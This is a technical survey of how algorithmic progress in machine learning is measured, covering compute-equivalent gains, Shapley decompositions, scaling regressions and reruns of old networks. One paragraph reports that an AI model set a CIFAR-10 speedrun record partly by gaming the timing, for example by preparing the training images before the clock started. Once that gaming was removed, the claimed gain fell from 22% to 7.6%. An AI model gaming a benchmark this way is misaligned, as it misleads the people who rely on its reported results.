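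In Go, AlphaZero needed about an eighth of the compute that its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, had needed a year earlier. When OpenAI retrained its program for the video game Dota 2 after two months, the program reached its earlier strength with a fifth of the compute, partly because the game had kept changing during the first run. Hernandez and Brown caution that these gains mostly came from single research groups over short periods. The first version of a system often contains waste that its designers can remove quickly, so these rates are unlikely to last for years.

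### Later training records

Since 2018, most records for training to a fixed accuracy have been measured in seconds or dollars. Laboratories care about both, but these measures combine gains from better methods, better hardware and better use of that hardware. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, points out that training time can fall without any reduction in FLOP, for example if the processor spends less time idle or works with less precise numbers.

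*On the Efficiency of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) compares EfficientNet with a newer network, ConvNeXt, at classifying images on the same graphics processor. EfficientNet needs fewer operations to reach a given accuracy but takes longer, because it uses the processor less efficiently. Going by operation count alone, AlexNet's two graphics cards could have trained EfficientNet-b0 to AlexNet's accuracy in about three hours, instead of the five to six days AlexNet took. In practice, it would probably have taken considerably longer than three hours.

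DAWNBench, a Stanford contest, recorded the time and cost of training a network to 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. Hernandez and Brown report that the cost fell 184-fold in less than a year, from $2,323 to $12.60. By their count, the FLOP needed for nearly the same accuracy had fallen only tenfold in four years, so most of the saving must have come from cheaper cloud computing, faster chips and better use of them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports a fall from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021 and likewise attributes it to both hardware and algorithms.

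Training times are even harder to interpret. In the Stanford DAWN table, a 2019 run took 12 hours and 40 minutes on four consumer graphics cards and cost $19.00. A run by Alibaba Cloud in March 2020 took 2 minutes and 38 seconds on 16 large rented machines and cost $14.42. The second run was almost 300 times faster, mainly because it used more processors.

Newer contests don't extend the AlexNet series either. MLPerf, an industry benchmark, also timed training on ImageNet. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results* lists an accuracy target of 75.9% with ResNet-50 as the reference network, so the results mostly reflected changes in hardware and software rather than new network designs. By version 5.0, NVIDIA's list of the benchmark's seven tests no longer included image classification.

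AlgoPerf, another contest, isolates the effect of the training procedure, which entrants may change while the networks and hardware stay fixed. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) reports that only one entry could reliably train the contest's ResNet to its target within the time allowed. On a translation task, the contest's winner took more than twice as long as the fastest entry. The contest has since replaced its eight V100 processors with four A100s and revised its time limits, according to *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026), so times from different editions are not directly comparable.

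The most useful recent operation counts are for CIFAR-10, on which the best accuracy in 2011 was 80.5%. Jordan's method reached 94% with 3.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, 26 times fewer than the 2011 method used. Reaching only 80.5% would take Jordan's method even less compute, so the compute-equivalent gain at that accuracy must be larger than 26. A later version on Jordan's code page, *cifar10 airbench*, needs 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to reach 94%. For 96%, the page lists 3.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, about a tenth of what standard training of a small ResNet uses.

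Jordan concludes that the progress from 80.5% to 94% came entirely from algorithms. This is true of the operations in the final training run, but finding better algorithms also takes computation, because small improvements are hard to tell from luck. Jordan calculates that confirming a gain of 0.02 percentage points takes about 133 training runs. On a modern A100 processor, those runs would take 11 hours with standard training and 7 minutes with the new method. These experiments would have been very slow on 2011 hardware, so faster computers may have contributed to the progress even though the final run needs less computation.

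*fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that an AI model, Claude Fable 5, set the current record of 1.83 seconds for reaching 94% accuracy. Its method starts training on shrunken images, which need less arithmetic, and switches to full size later. This is an old trick on ImageNet, but nobody had published it for this contest. The model also gamed the timing, for instance by preparing the training images before the clock started. The measured improvement over the previous record was 22%, but it fell to 7.6% after the researchers removed this kind of gaming.

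### Effective compute from 2012 to 2018

Hernandez and Brown also combined their result with the growth in computing power. OpenAI had estimated that the largest training runs used 300,000 times more compute in 2018 than in 2012. Multiplying this by the 25-fold gain in efficiency up to 2018 gives the growth in effective compute:

300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million

A team limited to the methods of 2012 would have needed 7.5 million times the compute of 2012 to match the largest systems of 2018. It could have enlarged its networks, added data and adjusted settings, but not invented new methods.

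On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 80% of this growth and methods for 20%. In the comparison with Moore's law, methods had the larger share, 61%. The shares differ because most of the 300,000-fold growth in compute came from larger budgets and more chips working in parallel, not from the chip improvements that Moore's law describes.

Hernandez and Brown describe this estimate as more speculative than the rest of their paper. The factor of 25 comes from small image classifiers, while the largest systems of 2018 played games or processed language. Nobody had checked whether the gain was the same in training runs hundreds of thousands of times larger. They think 25 is more likely too low than too high, partly because algorithmic efficiency improved faster in translation. They are unsure whether hardware or algorithms contributed more to effective compute.

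### The gain from AlexNet itself

Hernandez and Brown think the figure is too low, mainly because it leaves out whatever AlexNet itself gained over earlier methods. They believe that the first system to achieve something new usually represents more progress than the savings that follow, and suggest that such systems might be worth a factor of 100 or more. For example, they guess that enlarging DQN, a program that learned Atari games, until it matched AlphaGo at Go could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. These estimates are based on analogy rather than experiments.

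To measure AlexNet's own gain in the same way, someone would have to give the hand-designed systems of 2011 more and more compute until they matched AlexNet. They might never have matched it, in which case the compute-equivalent gain would be infinite.

Even a finite number would apply only at the scale of AlexNet's training run. With a thousandth of the compute, the same network might have been worse than the hand-designed systems. Its advantage would then have depended on enough computing power becoming available, consistent with the compute-bottleneck thesis, but the calculation would still attribute the whole gain to the algorithm.

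## Statistical decompositions of published models

Retraining works only for networks that somebody can still run, and each measurement covers a single target accuracy. Another approach is to collect the published results of many models, along with their dates, compute and training data, and fit a formula that predicts performance from these inputs. The formula can then estimate the performance of untried combinations that a Shapley calculation needs, such as 2020 methods with 2012 compute.

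Newer models usually have better methods, more compute and more data, so a formula can separate their effects only where the three did not increase together, for example when someone published a small model in a later year.

### Regressions on computing power

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, gathered results from 1,058 papers on image classification, translation and other tasks. For ImageNet, they fitted a line to 51 models. The error rate fell by about 22% of its value with every tenfold increase in computation, so halving it would take roughly 500 times as much computation. Computation explained 43% of the variance in the models' results, and publication year explained another 12%. With the year included, three years of newer methods were worth a tenfold increase in computation, so the computation needed to reach a given error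 rate halved about every 11 months.

The 43% is computing power's share of the variance among all 51 models, which includes differences between models from the same year. Progress is only the difference between early and late models, so the 43% is not computing power's share of progress. The regression also counts only the arithmetic for one pass through the network, so it leaves out any reduction in computation from training for fewer epochs.

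Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, made similar estimates for chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, and found that computing power explained 49% to 94% of the variation in performance. For chess the figure was 88%, much more than the half that Grace attributed to hardware. The remaining 12% covers everything else, including better algorithms. Chess programs improved as machines got faster, so the slope of a line fitted to ratings against computing power includes some of the gains from better programs. The line rises by 242 Elo points for every tenfold increase in computing power, whereas Deep Blue's designers expected about 200 points from a tenfold faster machine.

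### Accuracy as a product of two curves

Erdil and Besiroglu extended the ImageNet collection of Thompson and Greenewald's team and used 124 models. They took at most three from any paper, and left out reimplementations and networks that came from an automated design search. Their formula for top-1 accuracy is

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 towards 1. C is effective compute and D is effective data, both on a logarithmic scale:

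C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × ln(images)

Training compute enters as a multiple of AlexNet's 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the number of training images as a multiple of 1.28 million. A random term, which the full formula adds to the log-odds of the accuracy, covers whatever these inputs miss. The fitted values are:

| Symbol | What it measures | Estimate | Uncertainty range |
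|---|---|---|---|
| α₁ | AlexNet's effective compute | 0.889 | 0.584 to 1.920 |
| α_year | Yearly gain in effective compute from better methods | 0.159 | 0.028 to 0.212 |
| α_compute | Gain from more training compute | 0.154 | 0.075 to 0.229 |
| β₁ | AlexNet's effective data | 1.783 | 1.194 to 2.315 |
| β_year | Yearly gain in effective data from better methods | 0.019 | −0.036 to 0.089 |
| β_data | Gain from more training images | 0.063 | 0.038 to 0.089 |

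For AlexNet, the year terms and the logarithms are zero, so the predicted accuracy is σ(0.889) × σ(1.783) = 0.709 × 0.856, or 60.7%. Its actual accuracy was about 63%.

Because the model multiplies the two curves, a shortage of either input limits accuracy. Unlimited compute would bring σ(C) to 1, but with AlexNet's training images and 2012 methods, accuracy would still stop at 85.6%. This ceiling helps explain why the estimated halving time falls sharply for very hard targets.

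Suppose that compute grows 100-fold over five years while the photographs stay the same. The formula then predicts these accuracies:

| | Methods of 2012 | Methods of 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's compute | 60.7% | 73.2% |
| 100 times AlexNet's compute | 71.2% | 79.5% |

Compute alone adds 10.5 points and methods alone add 12.5, but together they add only 18.8. The Shapley values are 8.4 points for compute and 10.4 for methods, or 45% and 55% of the combined gain.

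In the satisfiability experiment, by contrast, more than half of the gain required both new hardware and new solvers. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula could not produce this result because it adds newer methods and extra compute together inside C, so either can substitute for the other at any scale. One version of the compute-bottleneck thesis supposes that a method can be useless below a certain amount of compute, and the formula cannot represent this.

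### Shares of credit in image classification

Erdil and Besiroglu calculated Shapley shares for 11 pairs of well-known networks, including these:

| Earlier network | Later network | Methods | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

ResNeXt-101 is a later refinement of ResNet. BiT-L and ViT-e are large Google networks trained on far more photographs than ImageNet contains. In *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a forum post about the paper, Erdil and Besiroglu round the overall split to 45% for compute, 45% for algorithms and 10% for data.

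Methods get most of the credit in the early years, and compute gets more later. The formula assumes that methods improve at the same rate every year, so their share can fall only if the other inputs grow faster, and the fall does not mean that research slowed down. One year of better methods is worth about a 2.8-fold increase in compute, so compute gets the larger share of the gain in C when it grows by more than about 2.8-fold a year.

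In the three years between AlexNet and ResNet-50, better methods had the same effect as a 22-fold increase in compute. The published shares imply that actual compute grew only about sixfold, and both networks trained on the same photographs. Later developers increased compute faster and also added photographs, so methods accounted for a smaller share of the progress.

Two accuracy gains in the paper's table appear to be wrong. It lists gains of 23.7 points from AlexNet to ResNet-50 and 24.0 from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, but its other rows imply about 13.8 and 17.6. The shares come from the fitted formula, so these mistakes may not affect them.

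### Compute-augmenting and data-augmenting progress

Erdil and Besiroglu distinguish compute-augmenting methods, which raise accuracy by making better use of compute, from data-augmenting methods, which do so by making better use of each training image. Of the 65% that methods contributed between AlexNet and ResNet-50, about 60 percentage points were compute-augmenting and 5 were data-augmenting. Across all the pairs, the compute-augmenting part was 4 to 11 times larger.

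This agrees with the retraining results, in which newer networks needed fewer passes over the same photographs. But the evidence on data is weak, because the uncertainty range of β_year includes zero and the dataset was too small to determine the data coefficients by itself. Erdil and Besiroglu had to add a mild assumption that most coefficients are close to zero. Without it, about 5% of their test fits gave unrealistic values.

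The halving time also follows from the coefficients. Halving the compute lowers C by α_compute × ln 2, and a year of better methods raises it by α_year. The time that methods take to make up for a halving is therefore

ln 2 × 0.154 / 0.159 = 0.67 years

Better methods double effective compute about every eight months. The published figure of 8.95 months is an average over many fits to random resamples of the models, with a range of 3.6 to 25 months. A doubling time of 3.6 months means methods multiply effective compute tenfold each year, while 25 months means they multiply it by only 1.4.

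The paper also gives the growth of effective compute as 100.96% each year. This figure is a logarithmic rate, α_year / α_compute, so effective compute is multiplied by e^1.01, or about 2.7, each year rather than doubling. Doubling each year would give a halving time of 12 months, not the paper's estimate of nine. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the nine-month figure as one of four estimates of how fast AI becomes more efficient.

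### Language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the same approach to about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023. A language model predicts the next piece of a text, called a token. Its loss, L, is lower when it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Ho and colleagues took the loss on three standard collections of text and fitted

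L = A × e^(−α_year × t) / N^α + B × e^(−β_year × t) / D^β

N is the number of weights, D the number of tokens in the training set and t the time in years. A and B are constants for each collection. The exponents α and β show how quickly the loss falls as the model and its training set grow, and the two yearly coefficients measure progress in methods. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted the loss of models left out of the fit, and chose one of the best.

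The estimates were 0.068 for α, 0.004 for α_year, 0.040 for β and 0.036 for β_year. Better methods therefore increased the effective number of weights at a logarithmic rate of 0.004 / 0.068, or 0.06 a year, and the effective amount of data at 0.036 / 0.040, or 0.90 a year. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two rates add up to 0.96, which gives a halving time of 8.7 months. The median over resampled fits was 8.4 months, with a range of 4.5 to 14.3.

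Nearly all of this progress in language models appears in the data term, while nearly all of the progress in image classification was compute-augmenting. The two results are hard to compare because any saving in data also saves compute in the language formula. The split between weights and data is also unreliable. Neither yearly coefficient is distinguishable from zero by itself. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho writes that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain to the weights. The combined rate was much more stable.

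Ho and colleagues estimated the total gain by extending the trend from 2014 to 2023. Over that period, better methods had the same effect as 22,000 times more compute, while actual compute grew about a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute and methods for 42%.

No pair of models in the dataset shows a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one. The 22,000-fold figure rests on the assumption that every improvement helps equally at every scale, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) disputes based on its experiments. Even the gain from a single innovation is uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimate the gain from the transformer at 7.2-fold, with a range of 3.3 to 46.

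Their Shapley shares divide the fall in perplexity, a measure that rises and falls with the loss:

| Earlier model | Later model | More weights | More data | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 13% | 47% | 41% |
| LSTM (2016) | Transformer (2018) | 79% | 0% | 21% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | 49% | 46% | 5% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 49% | 32% | 19% |

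A recurrent network processes text one token at a time, and an LSTM is a type of recurrent network designed to retain information for longer. GPT-2 and GPT-3 are large transformers made by OpenAI.

Ho and colleagues put the share of compute at 60% to 95% and that of algorithms at 5% to 40%. Their compute share includes the growth of the training sets, which the vision study counted separately, and this is part of the reason compute seems to have mattered much more in language than in vision. If data is added to compute in the vision table, the combined share ranges from 35% (AlexNet to ResNet-50) to 75% (ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L). That leaves a smaller gap between language and vision, and the two studies also measure performance differently.

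The uncertainty range in Ho and colleagues' paper has widened since the first version. The abstract published at the NeurIPS conference gives a halving time of 2 to 22 months, which means that methods multiplied effective compute by between 1.5 and 64 each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for a range of 2 to 6 times a year, which matches the narrower range in the first version.

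### What the yearly trend includes

None of these formulas measures methods directly. The yearly coefficient captures all improvement over time that compute and data do not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that labour and capital do not explain.

For language models, the leftover includes cleaner and better-chosen training text, which many people would count as data. It also includes the length of text a model can use to predict the next token. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that growth in this length lowered the loss by 10% to 60% as much as all the algorithmic progress they found. Changes in how researchers prepared the test texts may also have contributed, though probably not enough to explain the trend.

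Some computing power can end up in the leftover too. When a paper on image classification reported only its hardware and training time, Erdil and Besiroglu often assumed that the processors ran at 30% of their peak speed. If better software made them run faster, the compute estimate was too low and the method looked more efficient than it was.

Like the retraining measurements, the formula leaves out the compute used for the experiments behind each new method. One commenter on *Revisiting algorithmic progress* objected that algorithmic progress is really just compute and would stop if compute stopped growing. Another replied that most of these experiments are small, so they could continue even if nobody trained larger models.

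The reply is reasonable about a halt to the largest runs, but it does not justify treating the shares as causes, because cheap computing also makes small experiments possible. The 45% share for methods is therefore compatible with a larger role for computing power, but how much larger cannot be estimated from the published models.

### Differences between laboratories

Both the vision and the language formula assume that, in any given year, every laboratory had equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this assumption can distort the results. With only the data term of the language formula, the loss follows

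ln L = ln B − β × ln D − β_year × t − β × ε

Here ε is how much better a laboratory's methods were than their date would suggest. Nobody can observe ε, so the fitted formula omits it. The rate of progress is β_year / β.

If laboratories with better methods also train on more data, the formula attributes their low losses to the data, so it overestimates β and underestimates progress in methods. If they use less data, the formula overestimates progress. Whitfill finds both patterns plausible. Skilled laboratories may also be good at collecting data, but a laboratory that is already ahead may see no reason to pay for more. In simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between data and method quality produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%.

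Whitfill compares Ho and colleagues' estimate of β, 0.04, with the value of about 0.37 found in experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the methods fixed. Using the experimental value makes the estimated rate of progress about nine times slower. The halving time would then be more than six years, and the gain from 2014 to 2023 would be about threefold instead of 22,000-fold. If a link between methods and training set size explains the gap between the two values, better methods would have to go with smaller training sets. Whitfill calls the calculation a first pass and notes that the values could differ for many other reasons.

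Ho and colleagues had already suggested that a formula with small exponents is hard to tell from one with large exponents over much of the range from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 10²² FLOP, which covers about 80% of their models with known compute.

Whitfill's equations also imply that selection alone cannot account for the difference. When selection lowers the fitted β, it raises the fitted β_year by the same amount multiplied by the yearly growth in ln D. Correcting β from 0.04 to 0.37 would therefore mean subtracting 0.33 times that growth from a β_year of 0.036. The result would be negative, meaning that methods got worse, if training sets grew by more than about 12% a year, and they grew much faster than that.

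The same arithmetic shows that the original estimate depends heavily on β. If training sets grew 2.5-fold a year and the true β were 0.08 instead of 0.04, the estimated progress in methods would fall to zero.

Ho and colleagues also estimated, without using the formula, how much less compute later models needed to match three well-known ones. The halving times were 15, 6 and 7 months. These comparisons involve few models and depend on the chosen target, but they would be very surprising if the true halving time were six years.

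In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" but still believes that methods and data together multiply effective compute several times a year. One of his reasons is that different approaches give similar estimates. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the approaches use published models and could share the same bias. His comparison of two OpenAI models trained with the same compute is more convincing. The newer one, gpt-oss-20b, does much better than GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge, which suggests a gain of two to five times a year.

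*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, a later paper by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), suggests a similar rate. Epoch AI's list of estimates gives a factor of about 3 per year for the paper's statistical model, with a range of 2 to 40.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) dropped the assumption that all laboratories are equally efficient. It fitted scores on a difficult knowledge test for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with a separate efficiency term for each major developer. It estimated that Microsoft used compute 60 times as efficiently as small developers, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently.

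Progress common to all developers was equivalent to 7.5 times more compute between the first and last parts of the period. This is about 3.5-fold a year, measured between the midpoints of the two parts, which is a little faster than the main estimate of Ho and colleagues. Progress was therefore still rapid after allowing for differences between developers. But efficiency also varied 41-fold among models from the same developer, after excluding the least and most efficient tenth, so the estimate would still be too high if developers used their best methods mainly in small models.

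This study also shows that a share of variance can differ greatly from a share of progress. Compute explains 32% of the variance among all 809 models, but Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the best early model's performance to scale, and 88% of the best late model's. The top models' compute grew almost 5,000-fold, compared with a 7.5-fold gain from shared methods. The 5,000-fold figure is uncertain because OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.5, the late model in this comparison.

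### Few models, and none from before the breakthrough

Most of the 124 image classifiers date from the later years, leaving too few early ones to estimate each year's progress separately. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore assumed a constant rate, and they warn that the real rate may have varied. Ho and colleagues had little data from before 2017. They tested whether progress accelerated after various dates and found a pronounced difference only for 2017, but they did not consider this strong evidence of an acceleration. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also had too few models with known compute to test whether gains depend on scale.

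The vision formula is of little use for explaining the 2012 breakthrough because it describes only progress after AlexNet. This starting point matters more than the number of models. Extended back to the methods of 2010, but with AlexNet's compute and photographs, the formula predicts a top-1 accuracy of 54%, about six points below its prediction for 2012. In the contest itself, the winning top-5 error fell by almost 12 points over those two years, and the winners changed from hand-designed features to a deep network. The formula has no term for that change and treats the methods of 2010 as only slightly less efficient than those of 2012.

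## Rerunning old image networks with newer methods or more data

Erdil and Besiroglu had to use a formula to estimate the results of untried combinations. If a network is small enough, researchers can test such a combination directly by training the network and counting its mistakes. These reruns keep all or most of an old network's design and change the training method or the number of training examples.

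### A digit reader from 1989

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a convolutional network to read handwritten digits from American zip codes. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt it in 2022 for a blog post, *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now*. Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* later adapted the post as a course exercise.

The network had 9,760 parameters and was trained on 7,291 greyscale images of 16 by 16 pixels. The original team's workstation took three days to make 23 passes over the images. Karpathy's laptop took about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster, without using its graphics processor.

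The faster computer did not make the network more accurate. The original misread 102 of 2,007 test digits, and Karpathy's copy misread 82. An exact match was unlikely because he used different digits and had to guess some details that the 1989 paper left out, such as the wiring between two of the layers.

Karpathy then changed the training method step by step, keeping each change as he added the next:

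| Change | Passes over the training set | Test errors |
|---|---|---|
| None (copy of the 1989 network) | 23 | 82 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 23 | 87 |
| AdamW optimiser | 23 | 72 |
| Shifted images | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout and rectified linear units | 80 | 32 |

The 1989 network was trained to output +1 for the correct digit and −1 for the other nine. Cross-entropy instead penalises the network for giving the correct digit a low probability. With cross-entropy, it got every training image right but made slightly more mistakes on the test images, a sign that it was memorising. AdamW adjusts the step size separately for each weight, and its default settings also shrink the weights slightly, which discourages memorising. The largest improvement came from shifting the training images by up to one pixel in each direction. Dropout probably accounted for most of the improvement in the last step, because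 rectified linear units brought no substantial gain when Karpathy added them alone to the original network.

*Representation Learning on Large and Small Data* (2017) lists rectified linear units, data augmentation and dropout as AlexNet's three key ingredients. The last two steps of the rerun added the same three and cut the errors from 72 to 32. AlexNet's methods were therefore valuable even in a network thousands of times smaller, which is some evidence that they contributed to the 2012 breakthrough.

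### Dividing the credit between methods and data

Karpathy also tried a training set of 50,000 images, about seven times as many, with the old methods and with the new ones. The four error counts form a complete two-by-two table:

| | 7,291 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 1989 | 82 | 54 |
| Newer methods | 32 | 24 |

Newer methods removed 50 errors with the small training set and 30 with the large one. More data removed 28 errors with the old methods and 8 with the new ones. The Shapley values are

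methods: (50 + 30) / 2 = 40

data: (28 + 8) / 2 = 18

so methods get 69% of the credit for the 58 errors removed, and data gets 31%.

The gains overlap. Separately, the two changes removed 50 and 28 errors, 78 in total, but together they removed only 58. In the satisfiability experiment, the combined gain was larger than the sum of the separate gains.

The overlap arises partly because shifted images and dropout prevent memorising, as extra data does. But most of it arises because each change had fewer errors left to remove once the other was in place. Newer methods cut the errors by 61% with the small training set and by 56% with the large one. If the cut had stayed at 61%, the combination would have made 21 errors, close to the actual 24. Measured in percentages, methods and data therefore contributed nearly independently, and the methods' share on a logarithmic scale is 71%, almost the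 same as before.

The table has no column for compute, although the amount of computation changed too. The newer methods used 80 passes instead of 23, and Karpathy estimates that training would have taken almost 12 days on the 1989 workstation instead of three. The run with more data and old methods made 100 passes over 50,000 images, or 5 million presentations compared with about 168,000 in the original run, and would have taken about three months on the same workstation. Some of the credit assigned to methods and data therefore belongs to computing power. Karpathy found that extra passes alone did not substantially improve the original set-up, so more computation would have helped only in combination with newer methods or more data.

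Another complication is that Karpathy used different digits. He believed the 1989 dataset was lost, so he shrank images from MNIST, a later collection with 60,000 training and 10,000 test examples, according to LeCun and Cortes in *The MNIST Database of handwritten digits*. The original digits may survive. *zip info*, a note accompanying a set of digits scanned from American envelopes, gives the same image size and the same split into 7,291 training and 2,007 test images as the 1989 dataset, and thanks LeCun and the neural network group at AT&T for the digits. The note describes the test set as notoriously difficult and an error rate of 2.5% as excellent. Karpathy's final network had an error rate of about 1.6% with the small training set, but it might do noticeably worse on the postal digits.

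The counts are also small, so the difference between 32 and 24 errors could be partly luck. If so, the data's share would be even lower.

The most serious limitation of the rerun is that its task was so small. Training AlexNet took about seven million times as much arithmetic as training the digit reader. Residual connections and batch normalisation are of little use in a tiny network reading tiny images, and Karpathy notes that they become important only in much larger networks. He expected any further improvement to require a larger network, and therefore a faster computer than anyone had in 1989. Better methods could have more than halved the digit errors on the old workstation, but no method would have made it capable of learning to sort photographs into a thousand categories.

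### A plain network from 2010

In 2010 a team that included Schmidhuber trained a large network without convolutions on the MNIST digits and reached an error rate of 0.35%. The network had about 12 million weights and trained for some 800 passes on a graphics processor, with freshly distorted copies of the digits in every pass. *mnist-deep-mlp*, a 2026 rerun from cybertronai's online project to recreate old neural-network experiments, used a much smaller version with 536,000 weights. It reached an error rate of 1.17% after 15 passes, which took about 80 seconds on a laptop.

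Without the distortions, the small network's error rate was 2.0% to 2.2%, and according to cybertronai the large one's was about 1.6%. The larger network and longer training cut errors by about a quarter on ordinary digits, but by 70% on distorted ones. A large network can memorise 60,000 fixed images, but distortions keep supplying new ones, which makes the extra capacity useful. The distortion method dates from 2003 and became much more valuable once researchers had the hardware to exploit it, which fits the compute-bottleneck thesis well.

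The comparison is rough because the rerun also used weaker distortions and a slightly different optimiser. The original network used roughly 1,200 times as much compute, rather than the 50 or so times that cybertronai gives, because it was 22 times larger and was trained for 53 times as many passes.

Such reruns now take little time and effort to produce. cybertronai's *Schmidhuber Problems* (2026) catalogues 58 old experiments, and cybertronai's *Session Report* (2026) describes how teams of AI agents built the catalogue in about 41 hours. cybertronai designed these versions to run on a laptop processor, so they are better for checking whether an old method works than for measuring what more compute would have added.

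### ResNet-50 with later training recipes

On ImageNet, a harder test, the standard old network is ResNet-50, from 2015. Researchers often used it as the baseline for newer designs, but they usually trained the newer network with newer techniques and compared it with ResNet-50's old published result. Some of the gain credited to the newer design therefore came from the training.

Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, left the network's design alone and changed only its training recipe, meaning the loss function, the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule, the augmentation and the number of epochs. Their recipes blend pairs of photographs or paste part of one photograph into another, and then train the network to recognise both objects. They developed three recipes of different lengths, here compared with a standard version of the original:

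| Recipe | Epochs | Training image width | Training arithmetic | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 224 pixels | 1 | 76.1% |
| Short | 100 | 160 pixels | 0.57 | 78.1% |
| Medium | 300 | 224 pixels | 3.3 | 79.8% |
| Long | 600 | 224 pixels | 6.7 | 80.4% |

The arithmetic column is calculated from the number of epochs and the image sizes, because an image with half as many pixels takes about half as much computation. Nearly half of the improvement, 2.0 of 4.3 points, came with less computation than the original recipe used. The other 2.3 points required almost 12 times as much computation as the short recipe. The improvement from "better training" therefore comes partly from better methods and partly from more computation, even though the network and the photographs are the same.

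These gains are much too large to be luck. Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with the medium recipe 100 times from different random starts, and accuracy was always between 79.50% and 79.98%.

An earlier study, *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.3% to 79.29% with hardly any extra computation, but it also made small changes to the network's design.

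Wightman and colleagues applied their long recipe to other networks without adjusting it:

| Network | Published accuracy | With the long recipe |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 71.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 80.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 82.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 82.9% | 81.6% |

Retraining improved the old ResNets, while the EfficientNets, which already had modern training recipes, stayed the same or got worse. EfficientNet-B0's published accuracy is a point higher than ResNet-50's. When both use the same recipe, it is 3.4 points lower, although EfficientNet-B0 still needs only about a tenth as much arithmetic per image.

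Using the same recipe for both networks is also unfair, because this recipe was developed for ResNet-50. Wightman and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a small vision transformer (a network that adapts the transformer design to images). ResNet-50 beat DeiT-S by 0.3 points with the medium recipe but lost by 1.2 points with a recipe tuned for DeiT-S. Switching from ResNet-50 to DeiT-S can therefore count as a small loss or a substantial gain depending on the recipe, so no single number measures the design's contribution.

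### How the parts of a recipe depend on each other

In *Revisiting ResNets* (2021), Bello, Fedus and colleagues started from the deeper ResNet-200 and added improvements one at a time. Eight changes to training raised its accuracy from 79.0% to 82.2%, and two small changes to the design raised it to 83.4%. They attribute three quarters of the improvement to training methods. The same training approach also raised a video classifier's accuracy from 73.4% to 77.4%.

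The three-quarters share comes from adding the improvements in a single order, with the design changes last. The order mattered among the training methods. Extending the training from 90 to 350 epochs, which roughly quadrupled the compute, lowered accuracy by 0.5 points because the network memorised its training images. Longer training helped only after Bello and colleagues had added techniques that discourage memorising.

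The effects of dropout and weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, also depended on each other. Adding dropout lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, and then reducing the weight decay raised it by 1.5, the largest gain on the list. Reducing the weight decay helped only once dropout and other techniques were already limiting memorising, so the 0.3-point drop doesn't measure all of dropout's effect. In a separate test with none of those techniques in place, the same reduction lowered ResNet-200's accuracy by 0.8 points.

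### From ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt

By the early 2020s, vision transformers had begun to replace convolutional networks in image recognition. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) investigated how much of the transformers' advantage came from features that a convolutional network could copy. They trained ResNet-50 with a recipe close to those used for vision transformers, then changed its design in stages to produce a network they called ConvNeXt.

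| Change | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with its original recipe | 76.1% |
| Newer recipe, with 300 epochs instead of 90 | 78.8% |
| Different number of layers at each stage | 79.4% |
| Simpler first layer | 79.5% |
| A separate filter for each channel, and wider layers | 80.5% |
| Rearranged layers and larger filters | 80.6% |
| Fewer activation functions | 81.3% |
| Fewer normalisation layers, of a different type | 81.5% |
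| Separate layers for reducing the image size | 82.0% |

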